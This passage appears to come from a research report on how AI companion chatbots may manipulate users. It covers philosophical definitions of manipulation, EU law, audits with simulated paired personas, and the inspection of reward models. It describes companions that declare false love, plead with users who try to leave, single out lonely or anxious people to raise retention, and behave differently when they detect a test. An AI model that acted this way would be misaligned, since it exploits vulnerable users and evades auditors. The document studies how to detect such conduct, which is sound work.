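The accounts differ most clearly when applied to particular companions. In each case below, the user becomes romantically attached. The table omits the strict version of the bypassing account, under which none of the five cases counts as manipulation. Whether a belief or emotion is faulty is judged by an objective standard. The verdicts are inferences from the definitions.

| What happens | Faulty beliefs or emotions | Hidden influence | Careless influence |
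|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks for a loving persona and gets one | No, if the user treats it as fiction | No | No, if the aim is to provide what the user asked for |
| The chatbot is warm to everyone | Only if users wrongly conclude that it has feelings for them | No, if users understand why it is warm | Yes, if the company chose warmth only to keep people using the app |
| It says it will suffer if the user leaves | Yes, if it can't suffer and the user believes it or feels guilty | Only if the user is taken in | Yes, if it would make the claim whether or not it was true |
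| It declares love when it infers that the user is lonely | Yes, if the user believes that it loves her | Yes, if she does not know what prompted the declaration | Depends on why it behaves this way |
| It does so because such replies raised retention | The same as in the previous case | Yes, and the commercial purpose may be hidden too | Yes |

A persona that the user requested is the least troubling case, although the request does not excuse everything the persona later does. Uniform warmth is more ambiguous. It can increase attachment without targeting particular users, as in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. Susser and colleagues would have little objection if users understood the purpose of the warmth, but Klenk would ask why the designers chose it.

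A companion's claim that it will suffer if the user leaves comes closest to an agreed case of manipulation. De Freitas and colleagues call a message emotionally manipulative if it invokes a specific emotion after the user has signalled a wish to leave, and tries to override that wish by exploiting emotional vulnerability. This definition does not require targeting or secrecy, so a plea that every user receives and recognises would still count. However, if a future companion could suffer, truthfully telling the user that it would suffer might give them a real reason to stay.

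The last two cases could produce identical transcripts. In both, a lonely user reads "I love you" on a bad evening. The first chatbot might be following a designer's well-meant instruction to comfort lonely people, while the second says it because lonely users came back after such messages. This difference in history matters little on Noggle's account if the resulting belief is equally false, but it is decisive on Klenk's. An auditor with only the transcripts could therefore judge whether the chatbot was manipulative on Noggle's account but not on Klenk's.

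The retention case is also a problem for the hidden-influence account. Susser and colleagues, quoted by Carroll and colleagues, describe manipulation as influencing someone "intentionally and covertly". Read strictly, this definition implies that behaviour nobody planned is not manipulation. That seems wrong, because the user is in the same position as if an employee had thought of the tactic. The account therefore needs one of the substitutes for intent.

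### Love, adaptation and informed users

A standard of rational persuasion fits romance poorly, since few people fall in love by weighing reasons. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that courtship often involves manipulation and may require it, and that a person who values making her own choices need not reject such manipulation. This is a strong argument against treating all emotional influence as wrong, but a much weaker defense of false claims or secret inferences, because someone can enjoy being charmed without agreeing to be deceived.

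The philosopher Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship. This helps explain why the same words can be acceptable from one partner and not from another. Lovers may expect flattery and a little deliberate mystery from each other, but they do not usually expect a third party to test which endearments bring them back and pass the results to their partner.

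Adapting to a partner's traits is not manipulative in itself. People often give an insecure partner more reassurance, for example. But a person who deliberately kept a partner afraid of abandonment, so that the partner would never leave, would be manipulative. For both humans and chatbots, the distinction depends on what the adaptation serves. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* uses the term "Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns" for designs that exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships, for the product's benefit and at the user's expense. A human partner may also be selfish but, unlike a learning system, cannot first test variations on a million other people.

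People can recognise an influence and still give way to it. Klenk imagines an expert in online marketing who begins to see advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how they work and tries to ignore them, yet she starts to doubt her decision not to have children. Users of a companion can likewise be influenced even though, as companies can point out, they know they are talking to software. That knowledge rules out one kind of deception, but a user can have it without knowing whether the companion treats her differently because she is lonely.

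Many users say that they are happy with their companions, which is evidence about their welfare. This evidence matters most to critics who object to manipulation only because it causes harm, a view few philosophers hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who manipulates a friend into not returning to an abusive partner. This may be the right thing to do, but an honest way to help would still have been better. Similarly, a companion could make someone happier through a tactic that its maker should replace with a more honest one.

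### Consent and changed wishes

A user who selects "girlfriend" from a menu agrees to something, but it is unclear how much. Carroll and colleagues argue that people can meaningfully consent to influence, for example by asking a recommender system to get them to learn more mathematics. A user could tell a companion, "I panic when people go quiet, so please reassure me." That request would cover extra reassurance, but it would not obviously let the companion use the same knowledge of her anxiety to plead with her when she tries to log off.

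A user who consents to a romance has therefore not consented to trait-based targeting. Accepting terms that let an app use data for "any purpose" does little to establish that consent, because the user has learned nothing about what the company will do.

One way to find the limits of a user's consent is to imagine telling her, "We declare love more often to people who seem lonely, because they come back more." If she would object, her earlier agreement probably did not cover the practice. If she would understand and still want it, Carroll and colleagues would call the influence persuasion, because she is aware of it and accepts it. Klenk could still call it manipulative, because the company chose the method for its effect on retention and not for any reasons it might reveal to her.

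The timing of a request for consent also matters. Many medical ethicists hold that manipulation can invalidate consent. If a companion asks for permission after months of declaring its love, the user might agree because of those declarations. A company that wants meaningful consent should therefore ask before the relationship begins, and should not let the companion ask.

Satisfaction raises the same problem over a longer period. Suppose that in January a user wants to chat with a companion for twenty minutes a day and to start dating. By June she chats for three hours a day, has stopped looking for a partner and says she is content. The companion has failed her if judged by what she wanted in January, but served her well if judged by what she wants in June. If its tactics changed what she wanted, her contentment is partly a result of the influence being evaluated.

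Her January wishes should not automatically take priority, since people change in good relationships too. Carroll and colleagues discuss asking users in advance how much time they would like to spend on a platform, and asking them afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. Neither answer is decisive, but a conflict between the two would be informative. It would help to ask users again after they have spent a few weeks away from the companion and been told how it chose its replies. If they still approved, that would deserve more weight than a high rating given in the middle of a conversation.

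### What EU law prohibits

The EU's AI Act contains two prohibitions that could apply, both in force since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) concerns manipulative techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) concerns exploiting vulnerable people.

| What an auditor would have to show | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
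| Its objective or effect | Materially distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision | Materially distorting behaviour |
| A changed decision | Yes, one that the person would not otherwise have taken | Not a separate requirement |
| Harm | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |

An effect is enough under both provisions, so an auditor need not prove that a company set out to distort anyone's behaviour. The word "purposefully" in the first provision could still seem to require a plan. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), published before the law was adopted, proposes interpreting the word using Carroll and colleagues' concept of intent, so that it would cover a systematic pattern but not an accident. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which do not bind courts, also accept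 that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training and use them without its provider intending this.

Article 5(1)(b) covers few of the traits that a companion might target. It is limited to vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, and attachment anxiety is none of these. The Commission's guidelines also exclude loneliness from social or economic situations, because anyone may experience it, and leave its exploitation to Article 5(1)(a). A companion that targeted lonely adults would therefore probably fall under Article 5(1)(a), which requires more to be proved. One that exploited the immaturity of fifteen-year-olds could fall under Article 5(1)(b).

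Falling in love fits both provisions poorly because it is a feeling, not a decision or an action. An auditor would have to identify what the user did as a result, such as buying a subscription, leaving a human partner or giving up sleep, and show that the system's tactics caused it. Significant harm would also be hard to show, since Kirk and colleagues found no average effect of warmth on emotional health, although a few people could still have been seriously harmed.

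Personalised influence is also hard to judge by ordinary legal standards. Carroll and colleagues cite the argument that the reasonable-person test fails when a message targets one individual at one moment. A company may also produce so many versions of a message that it cannot monitor or recover them all.

A plain falsehood is easier to prosecute than manipulation. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* describes how dating platforms used notices such as "someone likes you" to draw users back or sell subscriptions. The US Federal Trade Commission secured a permanent order against Match Group, one of the companies that did this. The order restricts deceptive advertising and requires clearer disclosures. A regulator could make a similar case against a company whose companion sent users false messages that a human was waiting for them, without first defining manipulation.

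### Signs of manipulation

The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests that applied ethicists often do not need an agreed definition of manipulation. They can identify the feature of an influence that prompts the charge of manipulation and ask whether influence of that kind is a problem. An auditor can likewise look for features that matter on at least one account of manipulation.

| Observable sign | Why it matters | What else could explain it |
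|---|---|---|
| The companion makes false claims about its needs, feelings or abilities | It may create false beliefs or unwarranted guilt | The user asked for a fictional character |
| Its affection changes with signs of loneliness or anxiety that the user did not ask it to respond to | It may exploit a weakness covertly | Good care also responds to distress |
| It becomes needier when the user tries to leave or cut down | It works against a wish that the user has just expressed | It is imitating lovers in fiction |
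| The behaviour grows when training rewards retention and shrinks when training does not | The training process selected it for its effect on users | Users may come back because the replies help them |
| Users object when they learn how the companion chose its replies | Their consent did not cover the method | The explanation may have been alarming or misleading |
| Users' beliefs or wishes move further than those of similar people with another chatbot | The influence had an effect | Honest persuasion changes people too |

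Researchers have already used the last of these signs outside romance. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards a hidden objective, and measures changes in belief to test whether an interface that discloses manipulation can counteract it. It builds on evidence that chatbots with hidden incentives can shift the beliefs of people asking for everyday advice. A study of companion chatbots could also measure changes in how much time users want to spend with the chatbot or how willing they are to see friends.

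Several signs together would be stronger evidence of manipulation than any one alone. Suppose a companion chatbot declares love mainly to users who seem lonely, does so even when they have asked it to help them meet people, and stops when developers retrain it without rewarding it for retaining users. Its maker could not then explain the behaviour as a service those users had requested or as a style learned from novels.

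## Testing a companion from outside with simulated users

An auditor who has no access to a company's model or records can still open accounts and talk to its companion. In a *paired-persona test*, the auditor has two simulated users who differ in one trait hold the same conversation with the companion, then compares the replies. No published study appears to have run a complete test of this kind on a companion app, but researchers have tried most of its parts.

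### How to run a paired-persona test

Suppose an auditor suspects that a companion pleads more with users high in attachment anxiety when they say good night. The test could go as follows:

1. Choose the trait, and write down in advance what will count as a plea.
2. Write pairs of personas that match in everything else. An audit of recommendation systems, *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), changes exactly one attribute of each profile, such as age or location. Here, both personas might be 29-year-old nurses with the same hobbies and friends.
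3. Reveal the trait indirectly. When a friend takes a day to answer, one nurse rereads her own messages for mistakes and the other barely notices. Neither describes her attachment style, since an explicit label could make a safety-trained model more careful.
4. Hold the requests constant. At fixed points, both personas send exactly the same words, such as "I should go to bed", and the auditor scores the replies to those messages.
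5. Run many long conversations in the app itself, each on a fresh account. Alternate between the two groups, so that an update halfway through affects both.
6. Give the replies to judges who can't see which persona received them.
7. Compare how often the companion pleads with each group.
8. Continue on the same accounts for several weeks, so that the companion's memory fills up, and repeat the whole test on new accounts after each product update.

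Replies vary by chance, so the auditor should also run each persona twice and measure how much the two runs differ.

Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Small Talk*, come closest to this design. They had a language model play people with one of seven lasting vulnerabilities, such as a fear of abandonment, and an automatic check rejected messages that named the vulnerability outright. The simulated users revealed varying amounts about themselves, then sent matched test messages. The earlier conversation significantly changed the replies in 119 of 832 comparisons. It most often affected whether the chatbot accepted or questioned the user's account.

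The type of vulnerability made no consistent difference across the four models. This is slight evidence against the idea that general-purpose models single out people who fear abandonment. However, every persona had some vulnerability, so there was no secure group for comparison, and the researchers did not test companion apps.

Their results also show that replies changed most when users had spent longer disclosing intimate things, and that most of these changes were still detectable four superficial messages later. If the anxious nurse confides more than the other nurse, the auditor may therefore be measuring the effect of confiding rather than anxiety. To avoid this, the two personas should disclose equally personal things, equally often.

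### Why average scores miss targeting

Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of users are susceptible, and that a companion pleads with 40% of them and 1% of everyone else. Its overall rate is

0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 1% = 1.78%.

A clean companion that pleads with 1% of all users would look almost the same. In 3,500 conversations with typical users, an auditor would expect about 35 pleas from it and 62 from the other companion.

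To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the auditor needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

conversations in each group. For rates of 1.78% and 1%, that is about 3,500 conversations with each companion. If the auditor instead compares susceptible personas with others on the same companion, the rates are 40% and 1%, and the formula gives 13 per group. The formula is unreliable when one group receives almost no pleas. An exact test needs about 17, so 20 per group is a sensible minimum. Forty conversations can therefore do the work of 7,000.

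This calculation assumes that the auditor has picked the right trait and that the judges make no mistakes. If only half of the supposedly susceptible personas set off the behaviour, their rate falls to 20.5%, and the formula gives 36 conversations per group. If the companion responds to a cue that none of the personas show, like the favourite colour in the simulation by Williams and colleagues, the test will not detect the targeting however long it runs. Subtler targeting also takes more conversations to detect. The auditor would need about 680 per group to distinguish a rate of 15% from one of 10%.

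The conversations must also be independent. If the auditor runs five conversations with each of four personas, and results for the same persona have a correlation of 0.5, the 20 conversations contain about as much information as 20/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or roughly seven, independent ones. Twenty different pairs of personas are therefore better than one pair used twenty times. An auditor who tests many traits also needs a stricter threshold, because at the 5% level about one comparison in twenty will raise a false alarm.

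### Benchmarks of companionship

Most existing tests are designed to compare chatbots with one another, not how one chatbot treats different users. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) is a benchmark of 368 single messages based on Reddit posts about AI companions. In one message, the user says that only the chatbot truly understands them. A language model rates each reply for four behaviours that reinforce companionship, such as presenting itself as human or prolonging the conversation, and four that set boundaries, such as suggesting that the user talk to other people.

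All four models in the original test reinforced companionship more than they set boundaries. Google's Gemma-3 did so most and Microsoft's Phi-4 least. Kaffee and colleagues warn that models set fewer boundaries as users' vulnerability increases. The messages from vulnerable users also differed in content, so this may not be evidence of targeting. The pattern also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4 was among the least likely to set boundaries with vulnerable users, while OpenAI's o3-mini set more.

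INTIMA drew partly on DarkBench (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which looks for *dark patterns* in language models' replies. A dark pattern is a design that benefits its maker at the user's expense, whether or not the maker intended it. A chatbot's average score on either benchmark does not show whether it treats susceptible users differently.

Tests that use single messages also miss behaviour that develops during a conversation. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) had a simulated user hold five-turn conversations with chatbots and looked for 14 human-like behaviours. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) reports that for nine of these, at least half of the instances first appeared after the opening turn. Kwok and colleagues later applied the same measures, along with INTIMA's, to eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. All eight expressed more empathy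 and did more to prolong the conversation than the human supporters in a collection of emotional-support conversations.

Singh and colleagues had a language model play four people, including a recently widowed retiree, in conversations of up to 12 turns. In some conversations the user grew steadily more attached to the chatbot, and in matched controls they did not. By the main judge's ratings, six of the eight chatbots encouraged the relationship significantly more when the user treated the chatbot as human, grew attached to it and depended on it all at once. But the same widower appears in both versions, so this comparison shows how chatbots respond to declarations of attachment, not how they treat people who are prone to it.

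Developers' own tests can also miss a chatbot that targets susceptible users, unless they report results for those users separately. The sycophancy tests that OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o update could detect a chatbot that flatters everyone, but standard sycophancy tests missed the targeting in the simulation by Williams and colleagues.

### Tests that vary the user's vulnerability

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, ran a test closer to this report's question. They gave each simulated user one of five vulnerabilities and one of six aims. The vulnerabilities included insecure attachment, with fear of abandonment and reassurance seeking, and the aims included depending on the chatbot. The simulated users held 810 conversations with nine models, and another model scored the chatbots' behaviour from 1 (no concern)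 to 10 (clearly harmful).

Psychologically healthy users received significantly less concerning replies than vulnerable users with the same aims. Scores for insecure attachment were in the middle, below those for psychosis and mania. Models differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 and GPT-5 averaged 3.02, while Grok 4 scored much worse.

These results show that chatbots can behave worse with vulnerable people, but the simulated users had instructions to provoke failures, and they wrote different messages. The researchers argue that a supportive reply that suits most people can worsen a particular user's problem, as when a chatbot keeps reassuring someone who can't stop asking for reassurance. A chatbot that reassured everyone alike could therefore harm anxious users more without targeting them.

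In another experiment, the researchers replaced a chatbot's first seriously concerning reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's replies were less concerning for at least the next five turns. This suggests that a chance difference early in a conversation can persist, which is another reason to run each persona more than once.

The most closely matched simulated users come from research on delusions. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) simulated 30 distressed people in two versions, one with a delusional belief and one without. In some cases the belief involved emotional dependence on an AI. Both versions opened with the same messages, and raters with clinical training checked a sample to see whether the simulated users had followed their instructions. When users were distressed but not delusional, all six models confirmed delusions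 in fewer than 6% of replies. When users were delusional, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed below 5%, while the other four models confirmed delusions in 41% to 61% of replies. A test using only the non-delusional users would not have shown this difference between models.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) added time and memory to simulated-user testing in *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*. They simulated users aged 3 to 29, with three levels of vulnerability, over 30 days. Two of the six models, including GPT-4o, behaved worse with moderately vulnerable users than with highly vulnerable ones. The researchers suggest that obvious signs of risk trigger safeguards that subtler signs do not. An auditor who tests only extreme personas could therefore wrongly conclude that a companion is especially careful with susceptible people.

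Shen and colleagues also conclude that a test needs about 20 simulated days to give a stable result. Their main measure is the share of trials in which the average safety score so far is at least as high as the first day's score. By day 30, this share had fallen to between 38% and 56%, depending on the model. But random variation could push about half of the trials below their first-day score even if the chatbot never got worse. A stronger reason to test over several weeks is that a companion's memory takes time to fill.

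### An interface audit of five apps

Tests of conversation miss the features a company builds around the chatbot. Rauh and colleagues examined the apps themselves. From a list of more than 130, they chose five with large user bases and recorded a scripted walk-through of each in November 2025, using factory-reset phones. One researcher acted as the user in three stages: signing up, exploring the free version, and buying and then cancelling a subscription. The researcher also left each app unused for 4 and 25 hours to see what notifications it would send. For the second and third stages, two people independently annotated each recording and then compared their annotations.

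| App | Misleading, hidden or delayed information | Skewed or restricted choices | Human-like design | Stereotypes and erotica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 19 | 3 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 18 | 33 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 25 | 4 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 58 | 13 |
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 51 | 2 |
| Total | 87 | 100 | 171 | 55 |

The first two columns count dark patterns. The annotators recorded another 89 dark patterns that fit neither category, and 65 technical faults. The paper gives a total of 575 annotations, but its category counts add up to 567.

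Many of the dark patterns used the relationship to sell something or bring the user back. Linky, Paradot and Replika assigned levels to the user's relationship with a character, and users could unlock features at higher levels. Linky offered daily rewards on the screen that sold subscriptions. Replika displayed the companion behind its subscription offers and had it react happily to purchases. When the researcher said they planned to unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's character answered, "Wait, please don't go!" and said that it would miss the user deeply. This single reply shows only that the app can respond this way, whereas the farewell audit by De Freitas and colleagues measured how often such replies occur.

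The counts depend partly on how many screens an app has, and one annotation may describe a small "X" button while another describes dozens of suggestive notifications a day, so the counts don't measure rates of harm. The walk-throughs also cover only a new user's experience. Most importantly for detecting targeting, the walk-throughs of each app simulated only one kind of user. For Linky, this was a man looking for a female character, which may have affected how much erotic material the app displayed.

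An auditor could extend the method by repeating each walk-through with paired personas. Replika asks new users about their mental health, so the auditor could have just one persona in each pair report loneliness. The auditor would compare prices, notifications and recommended characters as well as replies, because a test confined to conversation could miss much of any difference in treatment. Of the 171 annotations of human-like design, 67 concerned the interface and 84 the model's output, and in the other 20 the annotators could not separate the two.

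### Can simulated users stand in for real ones?

A persona can easily become a caricature. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) analysed real conversations with AI companions. Claims that only the AI could meet the user's needs appeared in five transcripts (6.9%), and distress about the attachment appeared in two (2.8%), though one or both of those users expressed it repeatedly. A persona who says every evening that the companion is all she has would therefore resemble very few real users. An auditor may worry most about those few, but a companion could also detect milder cases from cues the caricature leaves out.

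Simulated users may also describe a trait without acting on it. A model playing an anxious person may write about fearing rejection and then calmly accept a cold reply. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) tests whether simulated users act on their assigned traits when nothing in the situation prompts them to.

Researchers often check realism by asking people how natural a conversation seems. The 27 clinicians in Weilnhammer and colleagues' study gave simulated exchanges an average of 4.15 out of 5 and judged only 1% clearly artificial. *CompanionSim* (2026) uses a similar scale to compare simulated conversations with real ones. But a message can sound natural without being what someone with anxious attachment would write. A better check would use real messages from people who have completed an attachment questionnaire. Raters would try to identify the anxious writers among both the real people and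 the personas. If the anxious personas were much easier to identify than the anxious people, the auditor would be testing how the companion responds to cues it rarely receives from real users.

### Can models judge the replies?

Language models usually do the scoring, because people can't read thousands of long conversations. Singh and colleagues had two models score every conversation. The two models' overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.80, but the models reached opposite conclusions in 10 of 24 planned comparisons. In seven of these, they disagreed about whether an effect was positive or negative. They used the lower end of the scale differently, which a rank correlation does not measure.

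Much of the agreement also came from recognising which chatbots were worse overall. Among conversations with the same chatbot, the average correlation was only 0.47. This is the relevant figure for a paired-persona test, because that test compares conversations with a single companion.

Judges are more reliable when the behaviour is specific. Aquilina and colleagues compared a model's ratings with those of trained people. Agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.72 to 0.82 for safety, including whether a reply directed the user to outside support, but only 0.31 to 0.55 for aspects of empathy. The people also disagreed with one another about empathy. An auditor should therefore ask whether a reply urges the user to stay after a goodbye rather than whether it seems too warm.

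A model that labels conversations can err in one direction even when its categories are specific. The model Chu and colleagues used detected only about a third of the replies in which a chatbot pushed back, set a boundary or referred the user elsewhere. An audit that relied on it would make every companion look more accommodating than it is.

Random errors by the judge do less damage to a paired-persona test than to a comparison of averages. Suppose a judge catches 80% of pleas and wrongly flags 5% of other replies. Comparing the two companions in the earlier example would then require about 26,000 conversations each, up from about 3,500. For the comparison between personas, the number given by the formula rises only from 13 to 26 per group.

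This holds only if the judge makes the same errors with both groups. A judge who can see that a user is anxious may interpret ordinary tenderness as pleading, so judges should first see each reply without the persona's earlier messages. Length can also bias the result. Kaffee and colleagues found that longer replies were more likely to show any of the behaviours they studied. If anxious personas receive longer replies, the auditor should check whether the difference remains among replies of similar length.

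### Companions that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it detects a test. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no case in which a chatbot recognised the audit, and Singh and colleagues saw no sign of suspicion. This is weak evidence, since a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. A company could also identify test accounts from their payment details or unusually regular hours and serve them a different version.

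If a companion treated both personas more carefully during a test, the difference in how it treated them would shrink, and the auditor might miss real targeting. If only the anxious persona seemed artificial, the companion might even treat her better than the other one. Auditors can reduce these risks by using ordinary phones, chatting at irregular hours and including plenty of dull conversation. Testing through a developer interface would be easier, but it can leave out the app's own instructions, memory and filters, a limitation Weilnhammer and colleagues acknowledge in their own study.

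### Suitable care for a lonely user

A difference in replies is not necessarily a fault. In one of Kwok and colleagues' conversations, a user told GPT-5.6 Sol about panic attacks. Several messages later, when the user mentioned having to find some project instructions, the model advised stopping if the search set off another attack and asking a trusted adult for help. Some users might find this advice intrusive, but it directs them to other people and does nothing to prolong the conversation.

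Care and targeting are hardest to tell apart when the user wants comfort, because both produce a warm reply. An auditor learns more from moments when the user's plans conflict with further use of the app:

| What a lonely user says | Suitable care | Harmful targeting |
|---|---|---|
| "Today was awful." | Extra comfort | Extra comfort |
| "I should go to bed." | A kind good night | A plea to stay, or a hint of something still to tell |
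| "My sister has invited me for the weekend." | Encouragement to go | Sadness at being left, or doubts about the sister |
| "I want to talk to you less." | Help with a plan | Hurt, or a sudden declaration of love |
| "Do you really miss me?" | A gentle but honest answer | A false claim that it does |

The replies in the right-hand column count as targeting only if lonely users receive them more often than others do. A companion that pleads with everyone may also be manipulative, but a paired-persona test would find no difference between personas. Extra warmth toward lonely users looks like care if it follows a bad day and the companion lets them go as readily as anyone else, but it looks like targeting if it appears mainly when they try to leave.

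Some cases will still need human judgement. A companion may be right to keep talking to someone who says good night in a way that suggests suicide. Reassurance can maintain anxiety in someone who seeks it compulsively, so extra comfort may not be good care. Once blind scoring has established whether the two groups received different replies, clinicians should therefore review a sample of the replies in context.

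### Why the replies differ

A paired-persona test is an experiment because the auditor decides which accounts reveal the trait, so a reliable difference in replies shows that revealing it changed the companion's behaviour. But training on feedback, a designer's instruction or imitation of fiction could each produce the same transcripts.

Repeating the test after updates can show when a difference appeared but can't isolate the cause, since companies often change several things at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

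If the app has a heart button, an auditor can also vary the feedback. All the anxious accounts would send the same messages, but half would give hearts to the companion's pleas and half to its plain good nights. If the two halves later received different replies, the app would be adapting to each account's feedback. This experiment can't test a policy that all users share, because a few hundred test accounts would barely affect a model trained on millions of conversations. There, an outside auditor can show that the companion treats susceptible users differently, but not that it learned to do so from feedback.

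## Inspecting the model, its reward and its training data

An auditor with internal access can examine the user reactions, the reward model trained on them, the policy trained with that reward model, and the policy's internal activity. The auditor can then test whether feedback caused a companion to treat susceptible users differently, which an outsider can't establish from conversations alone. No company appears to have published such an audit of a companion, but developers already run versions of several of the tests it would involve for other purposes.

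### Whose reactions the system learned from

The auditor should first list every point at which user reactions affected the system. A company can use reactions to reward the model, filter drafts, choose training examples, or decide which version to release. Nie and colleagues kept user signals out of the reward for reinforcement learning but used them to select training examples and judge new versions. A company that did this could truthfully deny rewarding its chatbot for thumbs-ups, even though thumbs-ups had shaped the product.

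The auditor then needs to find out whose reactions they were. The auditor could invite a sample of users to complete an attachment questionnaire and, with their permission, link the answers to their records. If the auditor relied on the company's guesses about which users are anxious, any errors in those guesses would carry over into the audit.

Suppose the training set contains a million rated replies, 2% of them to susceptible users, and that 1% of the companion's replies are clinging, whether or not the user is susceptible. As in the earlier invented example, susceptible users approve of 90% of clinging replies and 50% of honest ones, while other users approve of 30% of clinging replies and 70% of honest ones.

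| | Rated replies | Approvals, all replies | Approvals, clinging replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible users | 20,000 | 10,080 | 180 |
| Other users | 980,000 | 682,080 | 2,940 |
| Susceptible users' share | 2% | 1.5% | 5.8% |

Susceptible users give less than their share of approvals overall but almost three times their share of approvals for clinging replies. An auditor who checked only the overall figure would miss this.

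Heavy use can increase susceptible users' influence further. If 2% of users were susceptible and each sent five times as many messages as other users, they would account for about 9% of replies. The main constraints Nie and colleagues list for their training data limit any one character to 3% of conversations but don't limit any one user's share. The researchers also balanced short and long conversations, partly to retain "power users".

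To stop the chatbot from picking up superficial habits, the same team compared how often features such as emojis appeared in preferred and rejected replies, then measured those features in the chatbot's own replies after each stage of training. An auditor could count pleas in the same way. However, most of the team's features depended only on the reply, not on the conversation before it. Counting pleas without considering who received them would show whether a chatbot is clingy, but not whether it targets particular users.

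Finally, the auditor should check whether information about traits entered training. Sign-up answers and saved memory notes are easy to search for, but finding none is only weak evidence that trait information was absent, because conversations can also reveal traits. Meta's privacy filters remove identifying information before annotation and training. A message such as "everyone leaves me in the end" identifies nobody, so such a filter would probably keep it. Filtering may also make it impossible to tell which training examples came from the same person. If so, the auditor would need the company's records from before filtering.

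### What the reward model favours

A reward model can score any reply to any conversation, including replies that no chatbot ever sent, so the auditor can write two versions of a conversation, one with an anxious user and one with a secure user, and score the same replies in both. The replies should be similar in length and style, so that they differ mainly in how they treat the user's wish to leave.

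Suppose both users say, "I should go to bed," and the reward model gives these invented scores:

| Reply | Anxious user | Secure user |
|---|---|---|
| Warm: "Sleep well. I enjoyed hearing about your day." | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Clinging: "Please don't go yet. I need you." | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Boundary-setting: "Good night. It's late, and this can wait." | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Clinging minus boundary-setting | +1.2 | −0.6 |

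The auditor should compare the gaps in the last row, not the raw scores. Developers often train a reward model on pairs of replies to the same conversation, with the loss

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where x is the conversation, y₁ the preferred reply and y₂ the rejected one. Adding the same number to both scores leaves this loss unchanged, so nothing in training makes scores comparable between conversations. Subtracting one reply's score from another's within the same conversation removes any such offset, including the bias against long conversations in Meta's reward model.

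Here the difference between the two gaps is 1.2 − (−0.6) = 1.8. When the objective penalizes changing the model too much, training multiplies the odds of giving the clinging reply instead of the boundary-setting one by exp(gap/β). With β = 1, the factor is 3.3 for the anxious user and 0.55 for the secure one. If the original model gave only these two replies, and gave the clinging one 10% of the time, the best policy would give it to the anxious user 27% of the time and to the secure user 6% of the time.

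The example includes the warm reply because a policy can choose it instead of the clinging one. Clinging scores highest for the anxious user and warmth for the secure one, so a policy earns the most reward by treating them differently. If warmth scored 2.0 for both users, training would mainly make the companion warmer to everyone, even though the gaps would still differ.

A result like this, repeated over many pairs of conversations, would prove that the reward model favours targeting, but not that the policy had learned to target anyone. A strong penalty or another reward could prevent that, or the chatbot might never have produced a plea for training to reinforce. The result also would not show that anxious people prefer pleas, because the reward model might have generalised wrongly from a few users.

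An auditor should also check which conversations each reward was applied to. Han and colleagues trained Meta's assistant on hearts, helpfulness and safety as separate tasks, each with its own prompts. The safety reward scored replies to prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, while the hearts reward scored replies to prompts from real use. A safety reward used in this way might never be applied to a plea made at bedtime, even if it would have given that plea a very low score.

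Reward models are also noisy. The last one for which Nie and colleagues give results agreed with annotators on about 75% of replies to stored conversations and 65% of replies in live chats. An earlier model reached 72.5% on its own batch of stored conversations but only 56 to 58% on later batches. The auditor therefore needs the reward model that the company used to train the version under investigation, and enough pairs of conversations to average out the noise. If the difference between the gaps had a standard deviation of 3 across pairs, the auditor would need about 22 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 1.8. Scoring thousands would still take little effort, because nobody has to hold a conversation.

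### Comparing versions of the policy

To find out whether the policy acts on such a reward, the auditor can run a paired-persona test on the versions from before and after feedback training, with the same app instructions and memory. A stronger test adds a third version, which the company trains again in exactly the same way but without the suspected signal. The results might look like this:

| Version | Pleads with anxious personas | Pleads with secure personas | Gap |
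|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback training | 6% | 4% | 2 points |
| After training with the signal | 30% | 5% | 25 points |
| Retrained without the signal | 8% | 5% | 3 points |

The first two rows show that the gap grew by 23 points during training, but the company may also have added new romantic stories or changed its annotators' guidelines in that period. The last two rows differ only in the signal, so the 22-point difference between them is an estimate of the signal's effect.

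The strongest test of whether feedback caused the targeting is to retrain the model without the feedback signal and keep everything else the same. If the model pleads because it learned to from novels about jealous lovers, or because its designer told it to comfort anxious people, it would still plead after retraining. If the targeting disappears, it depended on the signal, unless the change is due to chance differences between training runs.

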